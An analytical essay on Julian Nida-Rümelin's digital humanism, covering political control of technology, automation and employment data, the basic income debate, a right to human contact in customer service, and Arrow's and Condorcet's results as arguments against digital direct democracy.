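# Julian Nida-Rümelin on digitization, work, democracy and the public sphere

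## Digital humanism and the case for political control of technology

Julian Nida-Rümelin is a German philosopher and former state minister for culture. He argues that digital technology should serve human purposes and that democratic politics must control it, a position he calls digital humanism. On this view, software is a tool, however capable it becomes, and people should use and regulate it so that they keep control of their own lives. He applies the idea to whether automation justifies an unconditional basic income, whether citizens should decide laws online, who should own the platforms where they argue, and what schools should teach.

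Nida-Rümelin's fullest statement of digital humanism is a book he wrote with the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld. The German original, *Digitaler Humanismus*, appeared in 2018 and won the Bruno Kreisky prize for the best political book of the year. The English edition, *Digital Humanism* (2022), has a new joint preface. Most chapters start from a science-fiction film, which keeps them readable and the arguments short. Nida-Rümelin alone wrote the more political companion piece, *Demokratie in der digitalen Transformation* (2022), for the Hamburg foundation Körber-Stiftung. This study turns the ethics into demands on German and European law.

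Nida-Rümelin has worked in some of the institutions he addresses. According to the Münchner Kammerspiele theatre's profile *Julian Nida-Rümelin*, he served in Gerhard Schröder's first government, became a director of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) in 2018, and was vice-chair of the German Ethics Council from 2020 to 2024.

In the 2022 preface, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe two strategies of digital transformation and suggest that there is "possibly" a third. The United States leads the first, a commercial strategy driven by markets, with business models based on marketing and a promise to improve the world through apps. China leads the second, in which the state uses digital technology to control citizens and stabilise autocratic power. The third would be more humane than either. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see its beginnings in European Union documents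 on "human-centered AI", admit that nobody yet has a clear idea of it, and offer their book as groundwork.

This is a crude way to classify countries, since American agencies also watch people and Chinese companies also sell advertising. It works better as a distinction between technology for the company, for the ruling party and for the citizen.

The commercial strategy comes with what the authors call Silicon Valley ideology, the belief that digital technology will solve social problems and eventually surpass the human being. They trace it to the Puritan hope for a community of the pure. Its engineers start with a humanist wish to make life better and end up with transhumanism, the project of using technology to carry people beyond their natural limits. The authors concede that the label simplifies, and much of the digital economy indeed has no such ambitions. An advertising company can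 damage public debate without believing that technology will save humanity, so the case for regulating it cannot depend on the label.

### From authorship to legislation

The argument begins with authorship, a person's capacity to act and judge for their own reasons and to answer for the result. For Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, an author chooses ends as well as the means to them. Their example of someone who loses authorship is the opportunist, who adjusts every wish to meet the least resistance and ends up determined by outside circumstances. In the Körber study, Nida-Rümelin applies the idea to politics. He holds that people have rights because they can take responsibility for themselves and shape their lives according to their own judgment. In a democracy they exercise authorship collectively, as free and equal citizens who each act for reasons and jointly shape the institutions they live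 under.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that software cannot be responsible for anything because it has no intentions and weighs no reasons. In their view, it simulates judgment, as its makers intended, but simulating a mental state differs from having one. They know of no principled reason why only biological matter could support a mind, so they leave open whether machines could have minds in the distant future, but they see no sign of a mind in present systems.

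If machines have no purposes, the good or harm they do depends on people. The authors call digital technologies "ambivalent", like every technology before them, and recommend an instrumental attitude, which means asking what a system can contribute economically, socially and culturally, and where it is dangerous. Nida-Rümelin gives the example of courts and public offices, where software strengthens the rule of law if it shortens procedures but endangers it if it takes over the decisions, so that nobody except the developers answers for them.

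The argument so far leaves open whether legislators, customers or engineers should do the choosing. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make the case for legislators in two passages on why individual choice fails. In the first, on personal data, they argue that telling users to be more careful is poor advice, because for much of the world leaving social media means exclusion from social and cultural life. The second concerns companies that shield themselves from their customers. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want customers to have a right to reach a human being, and because these companies are too large and dominant for competition to discipline them, only new laws will do. Where no single person can realistically refuse the terms, citizens can still set them together, and the Körber study gives the citizenry as a whole responsibility for the basic structure of society.

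The political conclusion depends much more on this last step than on the philosophy of mind. A free-market liberal can agree that software is a mere tool and still want buyers and sellers to set its terms, while someone who expects machines to have minds one day can want the same laws as Nida-Rümelin, or stricter ones. The argument needs evidence that leaving is hard and competition is weak. The book asserts both but offers little to persuade a reader who doubts them.

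### Two kinds of determinism

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject both physical and technological determinism, for largely unrelated reasons. Physical determinism is the thesis that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix every event, including human choices. Technological determinism is the claim about history that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt.

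They argue against physical determinism on the grounds that weighing reasons makes sense only if nothing has already settled the outcome. Adding chance does not help, since a random event is no more a person's own decision than a necessary one. They also borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge, because whoever predicted it would already have it. This is a good argument that people inside the world cannot work out the future in advance, but it does not show that nothing fixes the future. They acknowledge that the dominant view among philosophers is compatibilism, on which people can be free even if everything they do has a determining cause, but reply that it fits badly with how we see ourselves as agents. Compatibilists deny that it does.

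The authors answer technological determinism with the history of nuclear power. Engineers and politicians once promised unlimited, clean and carefree energy from nuclear fission, but many countries came to treat it as a transitional technology at best. The authors use this example to warn the car industry about what happens to innovators who dismiss objections. Several governments have since reconsidered nuclear power, which strengthens the argument against determinism because it shows that governments made a choice about the technology and some later changed it.

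The case for political control of technology and the authors' thesis about free will are independent. Even if physical laws determined every word of a parliamentary debate, the debate could still change what companies build. And people with free will can still find themselves in a race that none of them dares to leave first. So the case for political control survives if the authors are wrong about free will. This matters because their view of free will is the part of their philosophy that most of their colleagues would dispute.

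The race between companies and states is the harder problem. In its 2023 statement on humans and machines, the German Ethics Council asked whether technical progress serves human purposes or follows its own dynamic, to which people must submit. Blätter, a German political monthly, proposed that humans would prove they are in charge by voluntarily limiting themselves to AI as a tool and giving up the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark demanded such a limit at the end of 2024. If companies and states carry on regardless, that would show that nobody controlled the development, though control may still have been possible. That distinction matters less in practice with each round of competition.

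### What steering can still mean

Writing about Industry 4.0, the plan for networked and largely self-organising factories, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede that political programmes have not so far set off disruptive technologies. This is awkward for their case for political control, since one may wonder in what sense politics can be in control if it never starts a technological upheaval.

The concession probably goes too far. The US government paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and for the first nuclear reactors. The authors themselves mention American military research into electrical stimulation of the brain, and a European project to link a person's sense of self to a robot. The narrower claim that no government planned the economic upheavals that followed still holds.

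Governments can steer technologies they did not invent, as parliaments did when they wrote the traffic code for cars. Nearly everything the authors ask for is regulation of this kind. They would permit the step from driver assistance to driverless cars only if no program weighs one human life against another. They want companies to label letters and emails that software has written. Nida-Rümelin adds that universities and non-profit groups should be able to use the anonymised data that platforms now keep to themselves. He also wants a public communication network in the EU alongside the private ones, which goes beyond regulation because the public would have to build it.

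Timing limits all of this, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, too much depends on it. Social media fits the late case well because, as the authors observe, people cannot leave it without losing their place in social life. For the early case, Nida-Rümelin's article for the bidt, *What is digital humanism*, points to a research project he directed there with Alexander Pretschner on how developers can consider ethical questions while they are still writing the software. The idea is sensible, but it depends on developers and their employers wanting to know the answers.

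### Winner's objection

The American political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case against treating technology as a neutral instrument in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He first claimed that a technology's design can settle a dispute over power before anyone puts it to good or bad use. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick installed moulding machines that cost more than the old process and produced worse castings. Winner argued that their purpose was to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised the local union. His second, stronger claim was that some technologies require a particular political order, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

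Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that the outcome depends on how people use *and develop* the technology. A view on which everything depends on use looks vulnerable here, and comparing the computer to a much more complex shovel makes theirs sound like one, but their best examples are about design. They point out that nobody decides anything in the moments before a driverless car crashes, because somebody already made the decision when writing the program. If that program reduced injuries by steering towards the best-protected vehicle, it would punish people for buying safe cars, even if no driver misused anything.

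Nida-Rümelin comes closest to Winner when he discusses public broadcasters. They may post excellent material on Instagram, but they remain subject to the rules and algorithms of a profit-seeking company. Using the platform well does not change its structure, so he wants the broadcasters to have their own platforms.

The demands for legislation therefore answer Winner's first claim, which the talk of tools does not, because they cover design and ownership, where he located the politics. The instrumental view remains only as a thesis about responsibility. A machine has no purposes of its own, so some person or company chose its design, and the law can hold them responsible for that choice. This thesis is compatible with everything Winner said about McCormick.

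His second claim is harder to accommodate. If a technology cannot work without a certain concentration of power, rules about its design will not remove that concentration, and the only choice left is whether to have the technology. The authors are willing to refuse some uses outright, but they offer no way to tell in advance which technologies should be refused. Large AI models are a pressing case, because training the biggest of them takes computing power that few companies can afford. Nida-Rümelin treats Europe's dependence on a few technology monopolies as something a better legal framework can end. If the technology requires that scale, the law may be able to supervise the monopolists but not replace them.

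### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after Nida-Rümelin had finished both texts. The German book came out again in 2023 under a new title, with added chapters on ChatGPT and the metaverse, but his position did not change. In the bidt article, from about May 2024, he warns against treating ChatGPT as though it understood questions and gave well-meant advice. He calls this animism, the habit of attributing souls to lifeless things, and also warns against the opposite mistake of seeing human beings as digital machines. The Körber study describes both mistakes too.

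In 2025 or after, HeiCAD, the AI centre of Düsseldorf's university, announced a later keynote, *Digital Humanism*. The announcement repeats that only humans bear responsibility, but it differs slightly from the earlier position in two ways. The Silicon Valley that Nida-Rümelin opposes is now less Puritan and merges a libertarian faith in the global market with Nietzsche's superhuman. He also speaks of an "imperative of humane design", so the summary of the doctrine now includes the answer to Winner.

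Nida-Rümelin denies that machines have minds because he thinks even a perfect simulation of a mind would still be a simulation, so better models do not by themselves refute him. Some of the book's examples are outdated, though, such as the claim that software fails at picking out a street sign in a picture, which any child can do.

Generative AI poses a greater challenge to the premise about responsibility. Nida-Rümelin argues that nobody needs to credit software with beliefs to explain its behaviour, since people designed it to behave that way. Developers of a generative model choose its training data and objectives, but they do not write its answers, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld had already noted that even programmers cannot follow how a deep-learning system arrives at its rules. For self-learning cars, they reply that humans still select the examples and decide when the system has learned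 enough. This supports holding the developer responsible, but it is less helpful for judging the responsibility of the bank or hospital that uses the model, or of the user who asked the question. If only humans can be responsible, an injured person knows that the machine is not to blame but not which human is. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call for a new definition of product responsibility so that companies cannot evade it, but they do not explain how the law should divide it among developers, the organizations that use their models, and individual users.

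## Jobs, basic income and automated companies

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld expect digital technology to change many jobs without causing mass unemployment. They argue that paid work has not become scarce so far, although writers such as André Gorz, Jeremy Rifkin and Ulrich Beck had long predicted that it would. When machines replaced farm labourers in the nineteenth century, a huge number of jobs appeared elsewhere. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think this will happen again, with cultural industries such as video games employing some of the people whom software displaces.

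A series of failed predictions does not prove that the next one will fail, so their case depends heavily on the economic argument they add.

### The arithmetic of labour volume

Labour volume is the total number of hours that people in an economy work. Productivity is output per hour. It follows that

labour volume = output / productivity

and total hours fall only if productivity grows faster than output. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that digital technology has hardly raised productivity. They cite growth of 1.03% a year between 1994 and 2004, when web browsers spread, and historically low growth afterwards, even in countries that digitised quickly, such as the United States and Japan. They blame the products, since dating apps and social media matter little to the economy as a whole. While productivity growth stays this weak, they conclude, digitalisation cannot cause a net loss of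 jobs unless output collapses, which nobody seriously expects.

The 1.03% figure looks like the wrong one. It matches the economist Robert Gordon's estimate of growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. The formula needs growth in output per hour, which was nearly 3% a year in the United States in that period. American employment rose over the same decade, so the correction weakens the argument's premise but supports its conclusion.

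They also work through the case they think unlikely, in which productivity doubles within ten years while output grows by only 50%. The volume of labour then falls to 1.5/2 = 0.75 of its old level, and society can absorb the loss in two ways.

| Index, start = 100 | A quarter of jobs go | Everyone works a quarter less |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 150 | 150 |
| People in work | 75 | 100 |
| Hours per worker | 100 | 75 |
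| Output per worker | 200 | 150 |

The authors prefer shorter hours, which they say would be compatible with a 25% rise in real income. But output per worker has risen by 50%. If pay rises by only 25%, labour's share of output falls to five-sixths of what it was (1.25/1.5), for instance from 60% to 50%. Hourly pay rises by two-thirds while hourly output doubles. Perhaps they meant 25% as a cautious minimum, but they do not say who gets the rest.

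The example is also extreme, because doubling productivity in a decade takes growth of about 7.2% a year, and increasing output by half takes about 4.1%.

### What the formula cannot show

The formula is true by definition, so it cannot be used to forecast jobs without an account of how output responds to productivity. Hours worked can rise if better machines make a product cheaper and people buy much more of it. They fall if people already have enough of the product, as happened in farming.

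Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point to the car industry, which employs more people than it used to even though its production halls are largely deserted. Fersen (2026) challenges this kind of example in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*. When Mercedes-Benz opened its Factory 56 in Sindelfingen in 2020, it announced 25% higher efficiency and more than 1,500 workers in the same hall. Fersen accepts that new tasks have made up for lost ones, but argues that this happened only because people had an advantage over machines in the new tasks. Once machines do those tasks more cheaply too, new tasks will no longer make up for lost jobs. This is a better objection than a list of threatened occupations because it identifies the condition under which the historical pattern would end.

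Weak productivity growth alone does not protect jobs, because output may grow even more slowly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity in American manufacturing grew by just 0.5% a year between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2026. Output grew by only 0.2% a year, so hours worked fell by 0.3% a year.

Many workers can suffer even if the total number of jobs stays stable. Weber (2023), in *Digitalisierung und Regulierung am Arbeitsmarkt*, describes a simulation in which digitalisation removed about 1.5 million German jobs by 2025 and created another 1.5 million, compared with a baseline without it. Demand for ordinary skilled work fell by about 770,000 jobs, while demand for complex and highly complex work rose by about 800,000. A machine operator who loses a job cannot simply move into a vacancy for a software specialist. Weber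 also finds some support for the optimistic total in company surveys, where digitising firms either had no higher dismissal rates or offset higher dismissals by hiring more people.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The most famous forecast of mass automation, now mainly of historical interest, came from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. In 2013 they estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning experts they judged 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model to extend the judgements to 702. They estimated technical feasibility and did not try to count new jobs. American payrolls have since grown by more than 20 million jobs. Pfeiffer (2026), in *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?*, recalls the prediction about every second US job as one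 of the expectations of digitalisation that hardly came true. Few people today would rate writers among the safest occupations, as Frey and Osborne did.

For the economy as a whole, recent US figures support Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour by 2.2% and hours worked by 0.2%. But their explanation, weak productivity growth, no longer fits so well. Productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947. Hours have held up mainly because output grew as well.

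The third quarter did not break this trend. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a high annualised rate, but quarterly figures fluctuate, and productivity rose 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The division of the proceeds looks much worse for workers. Labour's share of output in the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly output rose by 2.2% but hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1%, while nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 17.8%. Inflation, market power and other causes may explain much of this, and these totals don't show how much AI contributed. Still, they show that an economy can maintain its working hours while passing little of the gain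 to workers, a possibility the authors' example leaves out.

Young workers may be an exception to the stability of total employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. The study cannot rule out every other cause, and technology companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

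Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a less alarming result for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, precisely enough to rule out average effects above about 1%. Both studies can be right, because employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of their current staff.

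Merten (2026) writes in *Derzeit tappen viele Organisationen in die Effizienzfalle* that more and more companies would rather invest in AI than in junior posts. But according to Reinboth (2026), in *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job*, IBM is creating entry-level jobs again after cutting them, and Ford has had to rehire in quality control.

AI's abilities have changed far faster than the labour statistics. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, because a freelance project comes with a brief and a definite product. But it does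 make productivity figures from before 2018 a poor basis for confidence about the 2030s. Nida-Rümelin allowed for this, since he thought a later, more industrial phase of digitalisation might raise productivity sharply.

Nida-Rümelin does not seem to have revised the forecast. In an interview for London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), he said that technological innovations "sometimes have immense effects" and gave ChatGPT as his example, but he also called AI systems "plagiarism machines without sources". When HeiCAD announced a masterclass with him, the reading list still included the 2018 book.

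### The case against a basic income

An unconditional basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld observe that its supporters range from employers' associations to left-wing anarchists, and that they all want to replace today's patchwork of social security with one simple system.

The authors' first objection to a basic income is its cost. They argue that even a payment at the level of a full-time minimum wage would require very high taxes, and higher ones still if many people stopped working. A rough calculation for Germany supports this. The 2026 minimum wage of €13.90 an hour comes to about €2,400 a month for full-time work. Paying that to some 70 million adults would cost about €2 trillion a year, nearly half of GDP. The net cost would be lower, because the state could tax the money back from people who do not need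 it and close some existing benefits. A payment of €1,200 a month would cost half as much, so the objection, though strong against a generous basic income, is much weaker against a small one.

They also fear that people would lose the ability to earn, because long absence from work drastically reduces earning capacity. Graduates therefore need to find jobs quickly, and the authors call it irresponsible to reward people for staying out of work. Weber cites good evidence for this danger from recessions in which almost two-thirds of cyclical unemployment turned into lasting, structural unemployment within a year, but those people had not chosen to stop working. The authors also do not consider that recipients keep all of a basic income when they take a job, whereas means-tested benefits shrink as earnings rise. A basic income can therefore give people less incentive to stay out of work altogether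 than the present system does.

They worry most about a society divided between the permanently employed and people living on transfers, and they consider a basic income a "capitulation". They also doubt that a life of ease would be a good one. They draw the message that "there is more to a good life than being fed" from Pieter Bruegel's 1567 painting of the land of milk and honey, and they find a modern version of that land in the animated film *WALL-E*, whose passengers have grown fat and apathetic on a spaceship where robots do everything. The message is true enough, but a basic income leaves people free to take a job, study or look after a parent, while the film's passengers have no work to do even if they want it.

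If the total amount of work does shrink, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would rather share out what remains, for example by cutting a 40-hour week to 30 hours. They also recommend lifelong learning, sabbaticals, easier movement between family and job, and more control over one's own time. Shorter hours would need retraining on a large scale, because a care home short of nurses cannot use the ten hours that an accountant gives up. Weber, who also prefers training to a basic income, thinks it unrealistic to expect people with families who have spent 20 years in a job to start an apprenticeship for a few hundred euros a month. He wants grants that match the needs of people in mid-career. His proposal is sensible, and it means that the alternative to a basic income will also cost public money.

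All of this assumes there will be enough work to share. In Blätter's *KI als das Ende der Lohnarbeit?* (2026), Philipp Humm argues that AI could raise production without human labour, and that paid work is therefore losing its power to integrate people into society. If he is right, it makes little sense to protect an earning capacity that no employer wants. The Swiss ethicist Peter Kirchschläger seeks a middle way. Kromp and Gulnerits (2025), in *99 %*, present his plan for a world in which paid work disappears, which combines a basic income with "Society-Time", a period of community service. Die Furche's *AI Must Be Disarmed* (2026) makes clear that he wants the income to be conditional, which addresses worries about idleness better than worries about taxes.

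### Van Parijs and the cash trials

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wrote the best-known defence of paying people who choose not to work, *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). The American philosopher John Rawls had suggested that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs replied that a liberal state should not favour those who love income over those who love leisure. He also argued, more originally, that jobs are scarce assets where wages stay above the level at which everyone who wants a job could find one. People with jobs then enjoy a gain that others would like to have, and someone who goes surfing gives up their share of the asset. He concluded that the state may tax this gain and divide it among everybody.

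Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld draw on Van Parijs to predict that many more people would live like surfers, but they do not answer his argument about fairness. They could have replied that the argument gets weaker as jobs become easier to find, since they expect jobs to remain plentiful. But their own ideal of authorship gives people some reason to want a basic income, because it would make bad jobs easier to refuse. They would have to show that the payment reduces people's control over their lives in the long run more than it increases it at the start.

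Two large trials have tested whether people who receive a basic income stop working. In the German Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, which the association Mein Grundeinkommen ran with the research institute DIW Berlin, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had low to middling incomes. A control group more than ten times as large received no such payment. The researchers reported in 2025 that recipients worked about as much as the control group, close to 40 hours a week on average. The recipients changed jobs more often and were more satisfied with their lives.

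The American trial was larger and found a modest reduction in work. Eva Vivalt and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), studied 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients earned roughly $1,500 a year less than the control group, while receiving $12,000 a year in payments. They did not find better jobs, contrary to what supporters expect when they argue that the money gives people time to search carefully.

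Neither result looks like a mass withdrawal from work, and the German one contradicts the authors' prediction for the young adults they worried about most. But recipients who know that the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep a job. Donors and foundations paid for the trials, so nobody in them faced the higher taxes that would finance a national scheme. Recipients also lived scattered among people without the payment, so they could not change what their friends and employers regard as normal. The trials refute the claim that a basic income quickly makes people idle, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would affect a generation that grows up with one.

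### The insurance contract

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld worry about automation's effects on customers as well as workers. They tell the true story of someone who arranged a liability-only policy with an insurance company employee, who misunderstood and entered liability with additional partial cover. The software then put into effect a contract the customer had never agreed to. For weeks it collected premiums and sent letters, and the customer couldn't stop it. When the customer cancelled the direct debit, the system issued notices and then threatened legal action. The process ended only when a phone call reached a real person who intervened.

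Nobody in this story meant any harm, there was no conflict of interest, and everyone agreed that there had been a simple mistake. Yet the customer received a stream of letters that looked as though somebody had decided to send them, and the company later admitted that nobody had. The authors see this as a path to an economy in which people are at the mercy of processes for which no human being is responsible.

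The example is a single anonymous case that began with a human error, but it illustrates the problem well. The software worked as its designers intended, and they had given customers no way to report that the premise was false.

### A right to reach a human being

Technology companies often leave customers to solve one another's problems in online forums. The authors doubt that competition will change this, so they demand a legal right to speak to a person.

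That reasoning suits Google or Facebook better than an insurer, whose customers can usually go elsewhere. Competition does sometimes bring human staff back. In February 2024 the Swedish payment company Klarna announced that AI would take over two-thirds of its customer service tasks and replace 700 jobs, but Reinboth reports that it is now hiring service staff again. No law required this, customers have no right to it, and Klarna could reverse course again when its software improves. Threatening to switch companies next year is also not much use to a customer who needs help with a disputed debit now.

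EU law partly meets the authors' demand. Directive 2023/2673, whose rules apply from 19 June 2026, covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance. Where the provider uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can insist on human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This comes close to the insurance story but may not cover it. The trouble there began after the customer had talked to an employee, so the right to human intervention would depend on what counts as a justified case. More specific EU rules on explaining particular financial products also take precedence over the directive, which could matter for insurance.

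Two older laws help in other situations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people, in most cases, demand human intervention and contest the result when a permitted, fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to offer users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. Neither law establishes the general right that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want to make a basic human right, and a customer with an ordinary product complaint may still be able to reach only a chatbot.

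A right to talk to a person would also help little if that person could only read out what the system displays. The insurance customer needed an employee with the authority to cancel the contract and stop the letters. A well-designed chatbot with that authority might have solved the problem sooner, but if it refused, the customer would still need a person who could overrule it.

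## Digital voting and representative democracy

Nida-Rümelin wants parliaments to control digital technology and opposes using it to replace them. He and Weidenfeld use "digital republic" to mean a direct democracy in which all citizens debate and decide through digital tools. They treat liquid democracy as the leading plan for one. Each citizen votes on an issue directly or gives the vote to a delegate, and can take it back. They understand why this appeals to people who feel ignored by remote elites, but they think it must fail because of problems that programming cannot solve.

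### Rousseau's assembly

The ideal goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who asked how people could live under laws and still be free. He answered that they must make the laws together. In the assembly, citizens put aside their private interests and look for the general will, what is good for all of them, and ideally they vote unanimously. Rousseau wanted no parties or lobbies, since these would bring private interests back in. Nida-Rümelin warns that in this model no human right, constitutional court or separation of powers limits what the assembly may do.

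The usual objection to direct democracy used to be that millions of citizens cannot meet in one place or follow the details of every bill. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that digital communication has made such practical objections obsolete. This concedes too much, since citizens still lack the time to read every bill, even if software can send it to them. Because Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give up the practical objections, they need an objection of principle. They take it from the theory of collective choice, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

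### Condorcet's three factions

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose three factions rank three bills, and any two factions together have a majority.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Z | X | Y |
| C | Y | Z | X |

X beats Y with the votes of A and B. Y beats Z with the votes of A and C. But Z beats X with the votes of B and C, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each faction's preferences are consistent.

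If parliament first compares two bills and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on the order. Z wins if parliament starts with X and Y, X wins if it starts with Y and Z, and Y wins if it starts with Z and X. The bill that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides which bill passes.

A faction can also gain by voting against its own favourite. If the first vote is between X and Y, honest voting leads to Z, which faction A likes least. If A votes for Y instead, Y wins that round and then beats Z, so A gets its second choice.

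### Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer voting rule removes the problem altogether. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking and meets four conditions:

- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences settle the result regardless of what everyone else wants.
- Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
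- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, so adding Z cannot reverse it.
- Unrestricted domain: people may rank the options in any order they like.

If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld state the theorem without mentioning the number of options or the need for a consistent ranking. Both qualifications matter, because majority voting between pairs of options does meet the four conditions. With three or more options, its results can form a cycle in which every option loses to another, as happened with the three factions, but this cannot happen with only two.

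Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result about tactical voting in the 1970s. If a rule picks one winner from three or more possible winners without using chance, voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld go too far when they write that *all* procedures are open to tactical voting, because in a simple majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

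This is awkward for the authors, because they imagine the citizens of a digital republic as thousands of people who merely click "yes" or "no". A single yes-or-no vote cannot produce a cycle, but a series of votes on rival proposals can, so a great deal depends on who draws up the ballot.

### Parliaments face the same theorems

These proofs apply to three factions in a parliament as much as to sixty million people voting on their phones. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept this but argue that parliaments have two safeguards. Coalition agreements commit a majority to one programme, so several rival proposals never have a chance of passing at the same time. Politicians must also give reasons in public, so anyone who argues for a bill and then votes against it has to explain why.

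The first safeguard is weaker than it looks. Suppose that A and B form a coalition and agree on X. C can offer B a deal on Z, which both prefer to X. A can then offer C a deal on Y, which both prefer to Z, and B can win A back with X, which both prefer to Y. The same cycle that could occur in the chamber now occurs in the coalition talks. A coalition agreement ends it because the partners promise to stop bargaining, and X becomes law without having become more popular. The agreement is still useful, since the government can plan and voters know whom to blame.

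Direct voting can achieve some of the same stability. In Switzerland, parliament may put a counter-proposal on the ballot beside a popular initiative. Voters can approve both and say which they prefer if both pass. LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for liquid democracy, uses a method devised by Markus Schulze that compares the sizes of majorities to find a winner even when most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The winner is then somewhat arbitrary, as is the result of coalition talks.

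Public reasons do not prevent much tactical voting either. Faction A could truthfully defend its vote for Y as a realistic compromise. The authors make a better point about responsibility, arguing that with so many participants nobody could check who voted how and with which arguments. A platform could easily record all this, but it shouldn't do so for ordinary citizens, because the secret ballot protects them from employers, relatives and governments. Legislators have to vote openly so that others can judge them. This is a stronger argument for representation than the theorems, and it would hold even if majority preferences were never cyclical.

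Nida-Rümelin thinks Arrow's theorem finally refutes the idea that democracy consists in converting individual preferences into collective decisions. On his view, citizens govern themselves if they can agree to their institutions because these protect their rights, make coherent policy possible and prevent anyone from ruling permanently against their will. But citizens could also agree to institutions that include a good deal of direct voting, as the Swiss have.

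### How often majorities go round in circles

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that cycles become more likely as the number of voters and options grows. This is correct if every possible ranking is equally likely. In that case, with three options, the chance that no option beats every other is 5.6% for three voters and 8.8% for a very large electorate. With ten options and a large electorate, it is about 49%.

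Real voters do not choose their rankings at random. In *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (2014), Adrian van Deemen collected studies of 265 elections and found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. That share may be too high, since researchers have more reason to write about elections with cycles. In *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Myers examined more than 10,000 polls from an online voting service that he runs. About 17% of polls with at least 10 voters had no option that beat all the others, but this fell to 2.1% with at least 100 voters and 1.2% with at least 300. So cycles were rarest in the polls most like a mass vote, the opposite of what the authors lead readers to expect.

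The Scottish economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why cycles might be rare. If people can arrange the options along a line, for instance from low to high spending, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, no cycle can occur with an odd number of voters. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after organised discussions and found that the rankings had moved closer to Black's pattern. This supports Nida-Rümelin's belief in deliberation, the public exchange of reasons before a decision. But the participants were ordinary citizens, so the finding does not favour parliaments.

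Budgets remain a hard case because, however one divides a fixed sum among three groups, two of them can always gain by taking money from the third. A digital republic would therefore need a body much like a government to put together a whole budget and defend it.

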